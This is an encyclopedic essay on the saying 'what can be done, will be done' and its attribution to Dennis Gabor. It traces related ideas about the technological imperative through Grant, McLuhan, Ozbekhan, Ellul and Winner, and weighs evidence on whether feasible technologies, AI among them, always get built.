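# Dennis Gabor's "what can be done, will be done" and the technological imperative

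## What Gabor wrote in Inventing the Future

"What can be done, will be done" is a saying about technology. It means that once people know how to make or do something, somebody will, whatever the objections. Those who repeat it often call it Gabor's law, after the Hungarian-British physicist Dennis Gabor (1900–1979), and trace it to his book *Inventing the Future* (1963). People usually say it to end an argument, since opposing a technology or declining to work on it looks like wasted effort if the technology is coming anyway. Some now argue this way about advanced artificial intelligence, among other technologies.

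The attribution is unverified. Writers usually credit the saying to Gabor without citing an edition or page number, and the sentence from *Inventing the Future* that does have a page citation seems to contradict it.

### Forecast and command

The words can be read as a forecast that everything technically possible will eventually be done. They can also be read as a command that what can be done ought to be done, because technical possibility is itself a reason to go ahead. The word "must" makes the two readings hard to tell apart, since "it must come" can mean either.

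A feasible technology that people never develop would be a counterexample to the forecast, so historical evidence can help test it. Whether the command is right is a moral question that history cannot settle. A person can also accept one without the other. Someone who warns that burglars will try every unlocked door is not recommending burglary, and an engineer who thinks society ought to build everything it can may complain that it doesn't. The two fit together rather badly, because a command makes sense only if people could refuse it, and nobody would need the command if the forecast were true without exception.

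Reading Gabor's phrase as a forecast often rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, but the forecast doesn't require that theory. Feasible machines might all get built because firms chase profit and governments fear their rivals. Those are social causes, which laws and treaties can at least in principle change.

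### The inventor

Gabor came from Budapest and trained as an engineer there and in Berlin, where Siemens and Halske ended his contract within weeks of Hitler's rise to power in 1933. He moved to England, worked for the British Thomson-Houston Company in Rugby, and taught at Imperial College London from 1949. He is best known for holography, which records the phase of a light wave as well as its amplitude so that a three-dimensional image can be reconstructed from the record. He had the idea in 1947, but ordinary light sources were too weak for it, and the technique became practical only with the laser in the 1960s, according to a short biography in Physics Today. He received the Nobel Prize in Physics for holography in 1971.

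According to the biographical entry *Gabor, Dennis*, he admitted to living on and for the compulsion to invent, and the inventions he missed haunted him. For his doctorate in Berlin in the mid-1920s, he built an oscilloscope with a short, iron-shrouded coil. He didn't realise that he had made a crude version of the magnetic lens that electron microscopes depend on. He recalled suggesting to his friend Leo Szilard in 1928 that he had the expertise to build such a microscope, but he did nothing about it. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll developed the first two-stage instrument in 1931. Gabor later claimed that he had the complete idea for a laser in 1950 but dropped it because he could find no student to take it on.

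Nothing shows that Gabor drew his law from his own life as an inventor, though that life could be read as a lesson that if one inventor hesitates, another will get there first. Other episodes fit the saying less well. In 1958 he patented a flat television tube whose concept closely resembled one that appeared in the United States the same year. The many fine wires inside made it hard to manufacture, and it never succeeded commercially, though companies kept returning to the idea for decades. Holography began as a way to improve the electron microscope. A government-funded industrial programme worked on that application from 1950, showed by 1953 that the method produced images, found no real advantage over existing instruments, and closed in 1955. In both cases the thing could be done, at least after a fashion, but cost or a lack of advantage kept it from coming into use.

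### The book

Lemelson-MIT's *Dennis Gabor* dates Gabor's growing preoccupation with the future of industrial civilisation to 1958. He had just received a personal chair at Imperial College, and in March 1959 he gave his inaugural lecture, "Electronic Inventions and their Impact on Civilisation". An abridged version appeared as an essay in the magazine *Encounter* in May 1960, on pages 3 to 16, under the title he would also use for the book, Gabor's *Inventing the Future* (1960). He expanded the essay's themes in what he called "a year of Saturdays", and Secker and Warburg published the book in London in 1963.

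Page numbers in Gabor's *Inventing the Future* differ between editions, so a page reference is of little use unless it names the edition. For example, a passage on pages 184 and 185 of the London edition is on page 207 of the New York one. Knopf's first American edition is dated 1963 in a library catalogue, but other references date it 1964 with a 1963 copyright. There is also a 199-page Penguin paperback from 1972 and a German translation, *Menschheit morgen*.

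*Inventing the Future* starts from three dangers to industrial civilisation: overpopulation, nuclear weapons and what Gabor called the leisure society, in which machines do so much of the work that people no longer know what to live for. Nigel Calder, the editor of *New Scientist*, picked up on the third and more unusual danger when he headed his March 1963 review "How to be dignified though useless". According to the biographical entry, Gabor saw a mismatch between technology and social institutions behind all three dangers. Engineers had kept inventing while the ways people govern themselves and share out work had fallen behind. He wanted inventive people to make "social inventions" their first priority, and he hoped to mobilise thinkers who would supply visions thirty or forty years ahead. He pursued that project from 1968 as a founding member of the Club of Rome, a group of scientists,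 industrialists and officials concerned with global problems.

This programme presupposes that institutions can change course. If technology alone determined society's course, there would be little point in recruiting inventors for the social side. An early reader in the journal *Management Decision* understood the book in this sense. The journal's notice, *Inventing the Future* (1971), presents Gabor's message as one of human power over the natural environment, with the use of that power "largely a matter of free human choice". The notice misdates the book to 1967, so it is weak evidence on details, but it shows that one reader, eight years after publication, did not find a law of inevitability in the book.

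Gabor's biographical entry describes him as an optimist in print and a pessimist in private, largely because he thought human behaviour was irrational. He also called the space programme "the last collective folly of mankind". That remark is evidence against at least the reading of "what can be done, will be done" as a command. The Moon landing was the great example in his lifetime of people doing something because they had learned how, and he thought it foolish.

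### The saying and the documented sentence

It is still unclear whether the 1963 book contains "what can be done, will be done" or something close to it. Even if it does, only the surrounding text would show whether Gabor was stating his own view, reporting the creed of his profession, or quoting the sentence to attack it. Given the rest of his writing, he is more likely to have been complaining about the idea than endorsing it.

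There is no such doubt that Gabor wrote "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." For its article *Dennis Gabor?* (2012), Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings to their sources, checked the passage against scans of the Secker and Warburg edition (pages 184 and 185) and a printed copy of the Knopf edition.

The passage begins, "We are still the masters of our fate." Gabor then says that rational thinking cannot predict the future, even with the help of any conceivable computer. It can only map what he calls the probability space, the range of futures open at a given moment. That map will be out of date tomorrow, when one of an infinity of possible states has become real. He adds that technological and social inventions keep widening this space, which is now incomparably larger than before the industrial revolution, "for good or for evil". After the sentence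 about inventing futures, he writes that the mental process of invention is rational but not deductive.

This passage conflicts completely with Gabor's law in tone, but less so in logic. Gabor thinks people are masters of their fate, which makes him a poor authority to cite for the claim that they have no choice. He also describes only one of countless possible states coming about, so most of what is possible at any moment never happens. A defender of the law could answer that Gabor meant whole states of the world, whereas the law is about single techniques, and every feasible technique might turn up sooner or later in whichever world comes about. People would then choose the order in which machines arrive and the institutions around them, but the same machines would eventually be built. The passage is consistent with this answer.

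Gabor's view of prediction is harder to reconcile with the forecast reading, which is a general prediction about technology, because he says that reason cannot predict the future. His remark about deduction adds to the difficulty. If nobody can deduce an invention before somebody makes it, nobody can say in advance what "can be done" includes. A believer in the law could still hold it in the abstract, but would have trouble using it to predict a particular machine. However, the word "still" in the opening sentence leaves room for a time when people are no longer masters, and a reader who wanted to argue that Gabor was a determinist might start there.

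The essay *You can't predict the future by inventing it* disputes the documented sentence itself. It argues that trying to invent the future gives no knowledge of it, because the most successful inventions change the world in ways nobody could have foreseen when they were new. The objection only partly succeeds against Gabor's own wording, since he had already given up prediction and claimed only that people can make futures, in the plural, which may turn out well or badly. It does weaken the idea of mastery, because someone who cannot foresee what an invention will do has only limited control over fate. But it does not support Gabor's law, since not knowing a machine's effects leaves open whether anyone will build it.

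People often confuse Gabor's sentence with a neater one, "The best way to predict the future is to invent it." Quote Investigator credits that to the American computer scientist Alan Kay, who dated it to a 1971 meeting between researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and the company's planners. Gabor gives up on prediction, while Kay offers a method for it, which is to build the thing oneself. Kay's fuller version includes the boast that clever people with reasonable funding can do almost anything that doesn't break too many of Newton's laws. That is closer to the spirit of Gabor's law than anything in Gabor's passage, though Kay too was talking about what people can choose to make, and he concluded in a 1983 article that "we're not helpless."

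These variants show why attributions to Gabor need caution. Calder reworded the sentence in his 1963 review as "we cannot predict the future, but we can invent it", and by 1968 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Orville Freeman, was quoting Calder's wording as Gabor's own. Later speakers and writers credited versions of it to the chemist Ilya Prigogine, the management writer Peter Drucker and, without any support, Abraham Lincoln. *The best way to predict the future is to design it*, a note on another version, found no evidence that the futurist Buckminster Fuller ever said it, although people have credited him with it since at least 2004. Other wordings have been wrongly credited to Gabor too. A quote-of-the-day article, TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it*, puts Kay's maxim under Gabor's name, and BBVA OpenMind's *Dennis Gabor, "Father of Holography"* cites the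 1963 book for "You cannot predict the future, but you can create it", which differs from the verified passage. Since even a sentence with a known page was misquoted and misattributed this often, a saying without one deserves more suspicion.

### His later writing

Gabor wrote about technology for another decade, and this later work helps to show what he would have meant by the saying if he used it. His next book, *Innovations: Scientific, Technological and Social* (1970), treats innovation as a force that can liberate and destroy. A review essay in The New York Review of Books quotes him on "compulsive innovation" and "growth addiction", and reports his plea that the industrial countries find their way to a new stage of civilisation offering "hope without material growth". These phrases come close to the idea behind Gabor's law, since a compulsive innovator makes things because he can't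 stop. But compulsion and addiction are illnesses, which a patient would be better off without and might, with effort, overcome. In a similar remark, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, he said that the most urgent task of present-day technology was no longer to satisfy primary needs but to repair evils and damage.

Gabor's *Banquet speech* (1971), given at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December, does not contain the saying. He told the guests that science had made the world better but not safer, and that two armies could now annihilate each other in seconds. He suspected that human nature was well suited to reaching the heights of industrial civilisation but badly suited to staying there. He proposed the same remedy as in *Inventing the Future*, asking the next generation to put wise social institutions first, and praised Alfred Nobel's foundation as a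 "brilliant social invention".

*The Mature Society* (1972) extends the argument to a world in which growth has stopped. Its main worry, according to Maddox's (1972) review in *The Spectator*, *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, was that technology would soon satisfy human needs so fully that people would lose the sense of challenge that had kept them going. Gabor wanted a society that was stable but not stagnant, and he hoped to keep it on course with computer models like those Jay Forrester and Dennis Meadows had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Maddox thought the age of leisure was as far off as ever and the models were no better than the assumptions fed into them. These are serious objections to Gabor's diagnosis and his tools, but not to his premise that somebody could steer society.

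He put that premise most plainly in an interview with the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans, published in German in *Die Grenzen des Wachstums. Pro und Contra* (Oltmans, 1974). Gabor said that, unlike other futurologists, he was an unashamed believer in norms and that people of action needed to be told where to go. He wanted to mobilise all of science and technology for inventions that were not yet profitable but that a stable society would one day be unable to do without. This is nearly the reverse of Gabor's law, because someone who believed that everything possible gets done would have no reason to fear that useful and feasible inventions would go unmade for lack of a market.

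Other parts of the interview fit a determinist view better. Gabor complained that free society has no brakes of any kind on growth, and he wanted to preserve the entrepreneur's freedom to innovate, which leaves few ways to stop a particular invention. But he also put the chance of a nuclear war between America and Russia in the twentieth century at zero, and he did not expect anyone to use biological weapons in that period. Both powers had already built nuclear weapons, so his confidence counts against the saying only if "done" includes using a technology as well as making it.

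## How the saying became a "law" and an imperative

Scientists troubled by nuclear weapons were expressing the idea behind Gabor's law in the 1940s and 1950s, before he published *Inventing the Future*. The short, quotable versions came mostly from critics of technology in the decade or so after the book, many of whom stated the belief in order to attack it.

### Before 1963

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took a bleak view in 1947. He wrote that he and his colleagues did "not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments" because the developments "belong to the age". A scientist who held back would only leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". The political theorist Langdon Winner quotes the passage in *Autonomous Technology* (1977)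 as an example of how trapped scientists felt after the war. Wiener was drawing a moral conclusion from a prediction that others would take up the work. If nobody else were going to do so, holding back would have been a good way to stop it.

Werner Heisenberg gave a similar argument in his memoir *Physics and Beyond*, where he reconstructs a conversation among German physicists held captive by the Allies when they heard about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared he might harm himself. Heisenberg argued that the individual scientist is replaceable. Without Einstein, perhaps Poincaré or Lorentz would have found relativity, and without Hahn, perhaps Fermi or Joliot would have found fission a few years later. He concluded that the discoverer bears no more responsibility than anyone else who might have made the discovery. Heisenberg wrote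 this from memory, so it is weak evidence of what anyone said in 1945. His examples are also all discoveries. Any competent laboratory could have found fission, but a bomb needs a government willing to pay for it, so his argument doesn't show that somebody else would have built one.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul turned this kind of thinking into a general theory in *La Technique* (1954), which appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. *Technological or Media Determinism*, by the media scholar Daniel Chandler (1995), quotes Ellul's definition of "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Ellul thought technique had become autonomous, obeying its own laws and reducing the human being to "a slug inserted into a slot machine". His book also quotes the French anthropologist and politician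 Jacques Soustelle, who came very close to Gabor's law when he said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." But Soustelle was speaking after the bomb had been built, when it was easy to call it necessary.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the best-known testimony of this kind at his 1954 security clearance hearings. A questioner asked whether his doubts about developing the hydrogen bomb had grown as the bomb came to look more feasible. He thought the opposite. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said one could argue against wanting the weapon even if one could have it. But the 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Once he saw how to do it, it was clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing", and the only problem left was what to do with the bombs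 afterwards.

Oppenheimer's testimony supports a narrower claim than Winner's conclusion that technical accomplishment has become a temptation no one can reasonably be expected to resist. Oppenheimer was able to argue against a clumsy design, and many feasible things are clumsy, so the quality of the solution won him over. He also separated the question of making something from the question of using it. He was describing how his feelings changed, which leaves open whether they should have.

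The mathematician John von Neumann, who also worked on nuclear weapons, made the claim about technology in general: "Technological possibilities are irresistible to man." Chandler, who takes the line from a 1971 book by the historian Lewis Mumford, says von Neumann wrote it with some alarm. It may come from von Neumann's essay "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), but the second-hand quotation isn't enough to confirm this. If so, a version of the general forecast was in print eight years before *Inventing the Future*, and Gabor contributed at most a new wording.

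### Grant, McLuhan and the Moon

The sentence took its familiar form in Canada. In October 1965 the philosopher George Grant spoke at an international teach-in at Varsity Arena in Toronto. His supreme example of "the autonomy of technique" was the space programme, which was consuming huge amounts of money and talent in both the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Grant, one leader of the American programme had said that since people can't change the environment of space, they will have to change man and produce beings with organs that are half flesh and half electronic. Grant summed up the attitude behind this as the belief that anything that can be done "must be done and it surely will be done". He complained that nobody asked any longer whether technique served human good.

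Grant's sentence combines the command and the forecast. He endorsed neither, but he believed people were acting on the command in a way that would make the forecast come true. According to McLuhan's New Sciences' *If it can be done, it must be done*, a collection of early uses of the phrase, CBC radio broadcast the speech on 10 October, the *Globe and Mail* printed excerpts two days later, and the magazine *Christian Outlook* carried the full text in November. Several reprints followed under different titles, which is one reason people date the passage differently.

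The media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who taught in Toronto, became associated with the saying during the Moon landing. On an ABC News panel in July 1969, the journalist Bill Moyers remarked, "Mr. McLuhan said earlier that if something can be done it will be done." This secondhand report contains the forecast but not the command. McLuhan himself worded the saying as a command in a 1974 article, "Liturgy and the Microphone". He wrote that the ordinary attitude to innovation assumes a "technological imperative": "If it can be done, it has to be done". People who accept it introduce every new means regardless of the consequences.

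McLuhan was describing an assumption he thought other people made. In *Understanding Media* (1964) he wrote, "We can, if we choose, think things out before we put them out," and in 1970 he made a documentary against the Spadina expressway, a motorway planned for Toronto. Anyone who knew only Moyers's remark could easily have thought McLuhan believed in inevitability. People may have misunderstood Gabor in a similar way.

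McLuhan's New Sciences leaves open whether Grant or McLuhan had the phrase first, or whether both got it from someone else, possibly the economic historian Harold Innis. The phrase may already have been circulating. The expression "technological imperative" was certainly in print before McLuhan's article. David Hertz (1970), a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, used it in *The Technological Imperative* for a duty to reform engineering education. He thought that engineers' successes had persuaded them they could achieve anything, while the unforeseen damage to the environment multiplied. His imperative was to teach engineers to assess a proposed solution properly before adopting it, which is roughly the opposite of what McLuhan meant.

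### "Can" implies "ought"

The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan gave the most compact version of the saying as a command in the title of a 1967 paper from the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, *The triumph of technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*.

"Can implies ought" reverses an old principle in moral philosophy, that "ought" implies "can". Under the old principle, people have a duty to do something only if they can do it, so nobody on a beach in Portugal has a duty to pull a swimmer out of a lake in Canada. This doesn't imply that people have a duty to do whatever they can, and most of what they can do is not their duty. The reversed version adds that implication, so that knowing how to build something becomes a reason to build it.

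Taken literally, the reversed principle is incoherent. A government that can dam a river can also leave it alone, so if it ought to do whatever it can, it ought to do both. Anyone who follows the principle must therefore have already decided which possibilities count. In practice, they count building the new machine but not leaving things as they are. The principle thus rests on a preference for novelty, which a defender would need to justify separately.

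Ozbekhan was interested in planning. According to the abstract of *The Triumph of Technology*, the title is "almost a riddle" and refers to a situation in which people view technology as triumphant. He traced Western technological civilisation to complicated forces that began partly with Galileo in the Renaissance and partly in the eighteenth century. In place of the reversed principle he proposed normative planning, in which planners would first establish norms, meaning the ends they want to serve, and then assess what is feasible in light of them. Strategic planning would follow. He expected that policy-makers would then stop deciding by "expediency" and start to think in terms of "relevance", presumably to the norms they had set.

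The order of the questions matters. A planner who starts from feasibility asks whether engineers can build a faster airliner and then looks for passengers. Ozbekhan's planner would start by asking what people need from travel, and might never consider a faster airliner. Gabor's defence of norms in the Oltmans interview puts him on Ozbekhan's side on this point.

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made the same criticism for a wider audience in *The Revolution of Hope* (1968), where he said the first principle of technological society was that "something ought to be done because it is technically possible to do so". The historian of science Charles Gillispie, however, seemed to approve when he wrote in 1977 that the outlook of Galileo and his predecessors included the conviction that "if something can be done it should be done". He was writing about the liberating influence of science, and the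 rule is easier to admire there than in a weapons laboratory because solving a problem in mechanics seldom hurts anyone.

An obvious difficulty with Ozbekhan's remedy is that new technology changes what people want. Planners can't set their norms once and judge every invention by them if inventions keep changing the norms. For example, donor hearts became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them.

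### Winner's imperative and Ellul's system

The example of the hearts comes from Winner, who used "technological imperative" for a more modest idea than Gabor's law, and one that is easier to defend. He defined it as the idea that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." A car is useless without roads, fuel, repair shops and factories. Anyone who chooses a means to an end must also supply everything that means needs to work. Winner divided these requirements into instrumental ones, such as the other machines and organisations a device depends on, and economic ones, such as energy, materials and labour.

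This imperative starts with a choice. Nobody has to have cars, but a country that decides to have them will end up building roads. The demands that follow can grow well beyond what anyone agreed to at the beginning. Once people depend on electricity, proposing to do without another power station sounds mad or malicious, so a practical requirement has become a moral standard. Winner compared the imperative to having a child, where one decision commits the parents to thousands of others. Societies can even adapt before the technology arrives, as when poorer countries reorganise whole ways of life to meet the preconditions for industries they don't yet have.

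Winner's imperative therefore gives little support to the claim that everything possible will be done. It explains why people who start adopting a technology rarely stop halfway, but not why they start, since a technology that nobody has adopted requires nothing of anyone. Winner knew that he was departing from common usage. He observed in a note that some people call Fromm's principle "the technological imperative", and he suggested "technomania" as a better name for it.

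Ellul returned to the subject in the same year with *Le Système technicien*, translated as *The Technological System* (Ellul 1980). He thought his earlier idea of a technological society was out of date because technology had "become a system". To illustrate this, he borrowed the writer Georges Seurat's comparison of old and new factories. In the old factories, groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, and a breakdown in one group left the others running. In the new ones, a single large machine performs each stage, material flows without a break, and the information from every stage often goes to one control room. A change or failure anywhere therefore affects the whole plant.

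If all modern technology resembles the second factory, people can rarely accept or reject an invention on its own, because each one supplies a missing part of something they already depend on. This claim is stronger than Winner's, and the factory supports it only by analogy. A country, unlike a factory, contains many plants that can adopt different methods. The example also shows that the motives can be ordinary. Seurat's view that businesses could "reasonably go to the limits of the possible" in the size of their machines sounds like the command reading, but his reason was that one big machine cost less than two small ones and produced as much.

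### Whether technology can make anyone do anything

Critics have long objected that this language treats technology as if it were a person, even though people have to pay for machines and switch them on. Chandler collects several such objections. The industrial economist Seymour Melman wrote in 1972 that there is "no machine in general", only particular machines that particular people chose from an array of options. He added that "machine mystics" leave their readers feeling helpless, which benefits the people in charge. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in 1976 that even the most senior managers were presenting themselves as innocent victims of a technology for which they accepted no responsibility. If enough people believe that a development is unstoppable, nobody will try to stop it, and the forecast will come true for that reason alone.

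Determinists can reasonably reply that they never meant it literally. The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz argued in 1976 that calling technology autonomous means that mechanisation has shaped organisations and habits so thoroughly that people now state almost every need as a technical problem requiring a technical solution. He said this attributes no occult quality to technology. Ellul wrote of the modern factory that "this gigantic structure is not alive in any way" and can't run without trained and responsible human beings. Winner similarly took "self-augmentation", Ellul's term for technique growing by itself, to stand for the work of thousands of scientists and engineers, each following beliefs that their society cherishes.

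This answers the charge of mysticism but weakens the claim. If the pressure comes from human habits and beliefs, it is a tendency with exceptions. Winner accepted that outcomes are not inevitable "in any absolute sense", and he quoted the art historian George Kubler's remark that a person can contemplate an action without committing it. So the careful determinists gave up the part of the saying that makes it a law, Grant's word "surely". The weaker claim is still useful. Winner pointed out that reciting "people are free to choose" explains very little about how railways or mass communications changed people's lives, and he thought his opponents too often stopped there.

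None of this seems to have made the saying much less popular. In his Madrid doctoral thesis, *El estudio del determinismo tecnológico en la opinión pública*, Jesús Romero Moñivas (2010) observes that scholars have refuted hard technological determinism, but that it is still perhaps the most widely accepted popular account of how technology and society interact. He treats it as a stereotype and looks for its sources in advertising, company press releases, political speeches, school textbooks and the like. People who already hear the idea from all of these hardly need a good argument to accept a slogan that repeats it.

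### The name "Gabor's law"

The variants differ in wording and in what they assert, as this table shows.

| Year | Author | Wording | Forecast or command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Oppenheimer | "one had to at least make the thing" | Command, about one weapon |
| 1955 (date uncertain) | Von Neumann | "technological possibilities are irresistible to man" | Forecast |
| 1964 or earlier | Soustelle, in Ellul's book | "Since it was possible, it was necessary" | Could be either |
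| 1965 | Grant | "must be done and it surely will be done" | Both, as a target |
| 1967 | Ozbekhan | "'Can' implies 'ought'" | Command, as a target |
| 1968 | Fromm | "ought to be done because it is technically possible" | Command, as a target |
| 1969 | McLuhan, according to Moyers | "if something can be done it will be done" | Forecast |
| 1974 | McLuhan | "If it can be done, it has to be done" | Command, as a target |
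| 1977 | Gillispie | "if something can be done it should be done" | Command, apparently approved |

Grant's version is the earliest of these to join "can be done" to "will be done", and it appeared two years after Gabor's book. Grant could have taken the wording from Gabor, but he named no source and nothing connects the two men. In 1969 Moyers, a well-informed American journalist, credited the forecast to McLuhan. Winner's book, a wide survey of writing on technology out of control, has no index entry for Gabor. An index can miss a name in the notes, but a recognised law of Gabor's would have been hard to leave out of a book on that subject. Today in Science History lists only one quotation under Gabor's name, the one about repairing damage.

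The earliest uses of "Gabor's law" and its French equivalent, *loi de Gabor*, are unknown, so it is unclear how these versions led to the name. It could have started in French, where Ellul had made the idea familiar, and his books from 1977 onwards are an obvious place to look for a link. It could also have started in German, since Gabor's book and his interview with Oltmans both appeared in that language, or in Italian, Spanish or Hungarian.

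The word "law" in "Gabor's law" has the same ambiguity as the saying, since it can mean either a description of what always happens, as in physics, or a rule that people must follow. The name also gives a Nobel laureate's authority to a sentence that had been circulating anonymously.

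## Whether everything possible gets done

Gabor's law is very hard to refute as a forecast. It has no deadline, so a believer can always reply that an unbuilt machine will be built later. It doesn't specify who will act, so it comes true even if only one doctor secretly does what every government and respectable laboratory refuses to do. It also doesn't specify whether "done" means invented or used, a distinction that mattered for Gabor's remarks on nuclear war.

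The word "can" also lets a believer in Gabor's maxim dismiss a failed project as never really possible. Someone might say this of Gabor's flat television tube, which proved very hard to manufacture.

The saying is false if it is taken literally and given any deadline. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it, partly because many would be worthless, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. A forecast is only worth discussing if it is about things that somebody has a good reason to want.

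### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version, which he called the technological completion conjecture: "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease ..."

The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it does not apply if humanity dies out or civilisation collapses and never recovers. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, so it covers many things that no engineer can build today. The conjecture is about capabilities, and several technologies can often provide the same one. The decline of the airship is no counterexample, because aeroplanes let people cross oceans by air.

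"Important" and "basic" are the vaguest words in the conjecture, and a defender could misuse them to dismiss every counterexample as unimportant. But the conjecture needs some such limit. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, omits both words and includes all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, so its version would again cover the caviar machine.

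Bostrom argues that choices about research affect the order in which people gain capabilities but not which ones they eventually gain. If funders neglect a technology, people may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He also names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people never reach it, however long they try, or people might never develop a technology that is within their reach, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent refusal would be an example of the second.

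He adds that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture therefore avoids the confusion in the word "done". But like Gabor's law, it has no deadline, so no number of decades without a predicted capability could refute it.

### The arithmetic of many actors

People who believe the forecast often reason that many actors could build a thing and only one needs to build it for the forecast to come true. Suppose that N actors could build it, that each has the same chance p of doing so each year, and that none influences the others. The probability that one actor holds off for a year is 1 − p, so the probability that all N hold off for T years is (1 − p)^(NT). The chance that at least one builds it in that time is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

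| Actors (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Years (T) | Chance that at least one builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10 | about 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 10 | about 98% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10 | about 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 200 | about 98% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why restraint by one actor can look pointless. If one of the twenty drops out, the other nineteen still have about a 98% chance between them of building the thing within ten years. If a rule shared by all twenty instead cuts each actor's yearly chance from 2% to 0.1%, their combined ten-year chance is no higher than that of a single unrestrained actor.

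The last row shows how the forecast can come true even under a good rule. If p stays constant and above zero, the total chance approaches 100% over time. But p may well fall as interest fades or a norm grows stronger. If the combined chance for all actors starts at 2% a year and gradually declines, halving every decade, the chance that anyone ever builds the thing is only about 26%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the actors are independent. If twenty laboratories all follow the decision of one regulator, they behave like a single actor, and the ten-year chance is 18% again. If there is an even chance that the thing is physically impossible, the 98% drops to 49%, because all twenty fail if it is impossible. Dependence can also make building more likely, as when a government hears that a rival is considering a weapon and starts its own programme. Whether assuming independence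 overestimates or underestimates the chance depends on how real inventors and governments affect each other.

### Inventions made more than once

The best-known evidence for inevitability is a list in Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Bell and Gray both devised a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, though nobody can know it in advance.

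The list supports Heisenberg's point that individual scientists are often replaceable. It can't show that everything possible gets invented, because it leaves out inventions that nobody made. Most of the entries, like Heisenberg's examples, are discoveries to which few people had any moral objection. An objection that Newton and Leibniz shared might have stopped them both, but the list doesn't show whether shared objections can prevent a discovery.

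It also doesn't show how common such coincidences are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten to any given project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, found that 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. The figure for US patents was about 0.02%.

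Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does within twenty years. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that all ideas are alike, and Clancy doubts both assumptions. Important ideas attract more people. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the chance that it goes unpublished for twenty years falls to 12%. The forecast is therefore much more plausible for ideas whose importance people can already see than for a typical paper or patent.

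In his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly gives two kinds of evidence besides multiple invention. Ancient civilisations on separate continents developed technologies in similar orders, and some modern measures of progress follow a steady curve despite attempts to shift them. His main example of a curve is Moore's law, by which computer chips regularly get smaller and cheaper, and he discusses it in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Gordon Moore thought it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies planned their research around it. Kelly objects that solar panels and batteries would have benefited from the same belief, yet they didn't improve at the same pace. Similar curves also began well before anyone noticed them.

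This is a fair reply to the idea that belief alone drives the curves. But a regular curve for something companies badly want to improve is little evidence about things that many people want to prevent. Kelly also reports that IBM raised its yearly improvement in disk density from about 25% to 60% once smaller rivals appeared, so managers had some control over the pace even there.

### Technologies that people held back

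Several researchers have looked for counterexamples, mostly to learn whether anyone could slow AI down. Grace lists ten kinds of technology that she guesses have substantial economic value, but where research or uptake seems drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and the genetic modification of foods. Even without such concerns, development can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

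Grace's list is good evidence that economic incentives don't make every technology advance as fast as it could. It is weaker evidence against the forecast, since people do run nuclear reactors, frack for gas and grow genetically modified crops.

The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, used a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases in October 2023, along with eleven plausible but uninvestigated ones and three cases of other kinds.

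The three investigated cases are geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists effectively prevented much of the research. But the main reason for doubt, also given in the summary, is that it's unclear who could have pocketed the value. Faster vaccines would have saved many lives in the covid pandemic but might not have earned Pfizer much more money. With benefits spread so widely, perhaps no single actor was very tempted to pursue these technologies.

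In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and he also discusses long delays. Maas had gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further analysis. They include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built. He also reports that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

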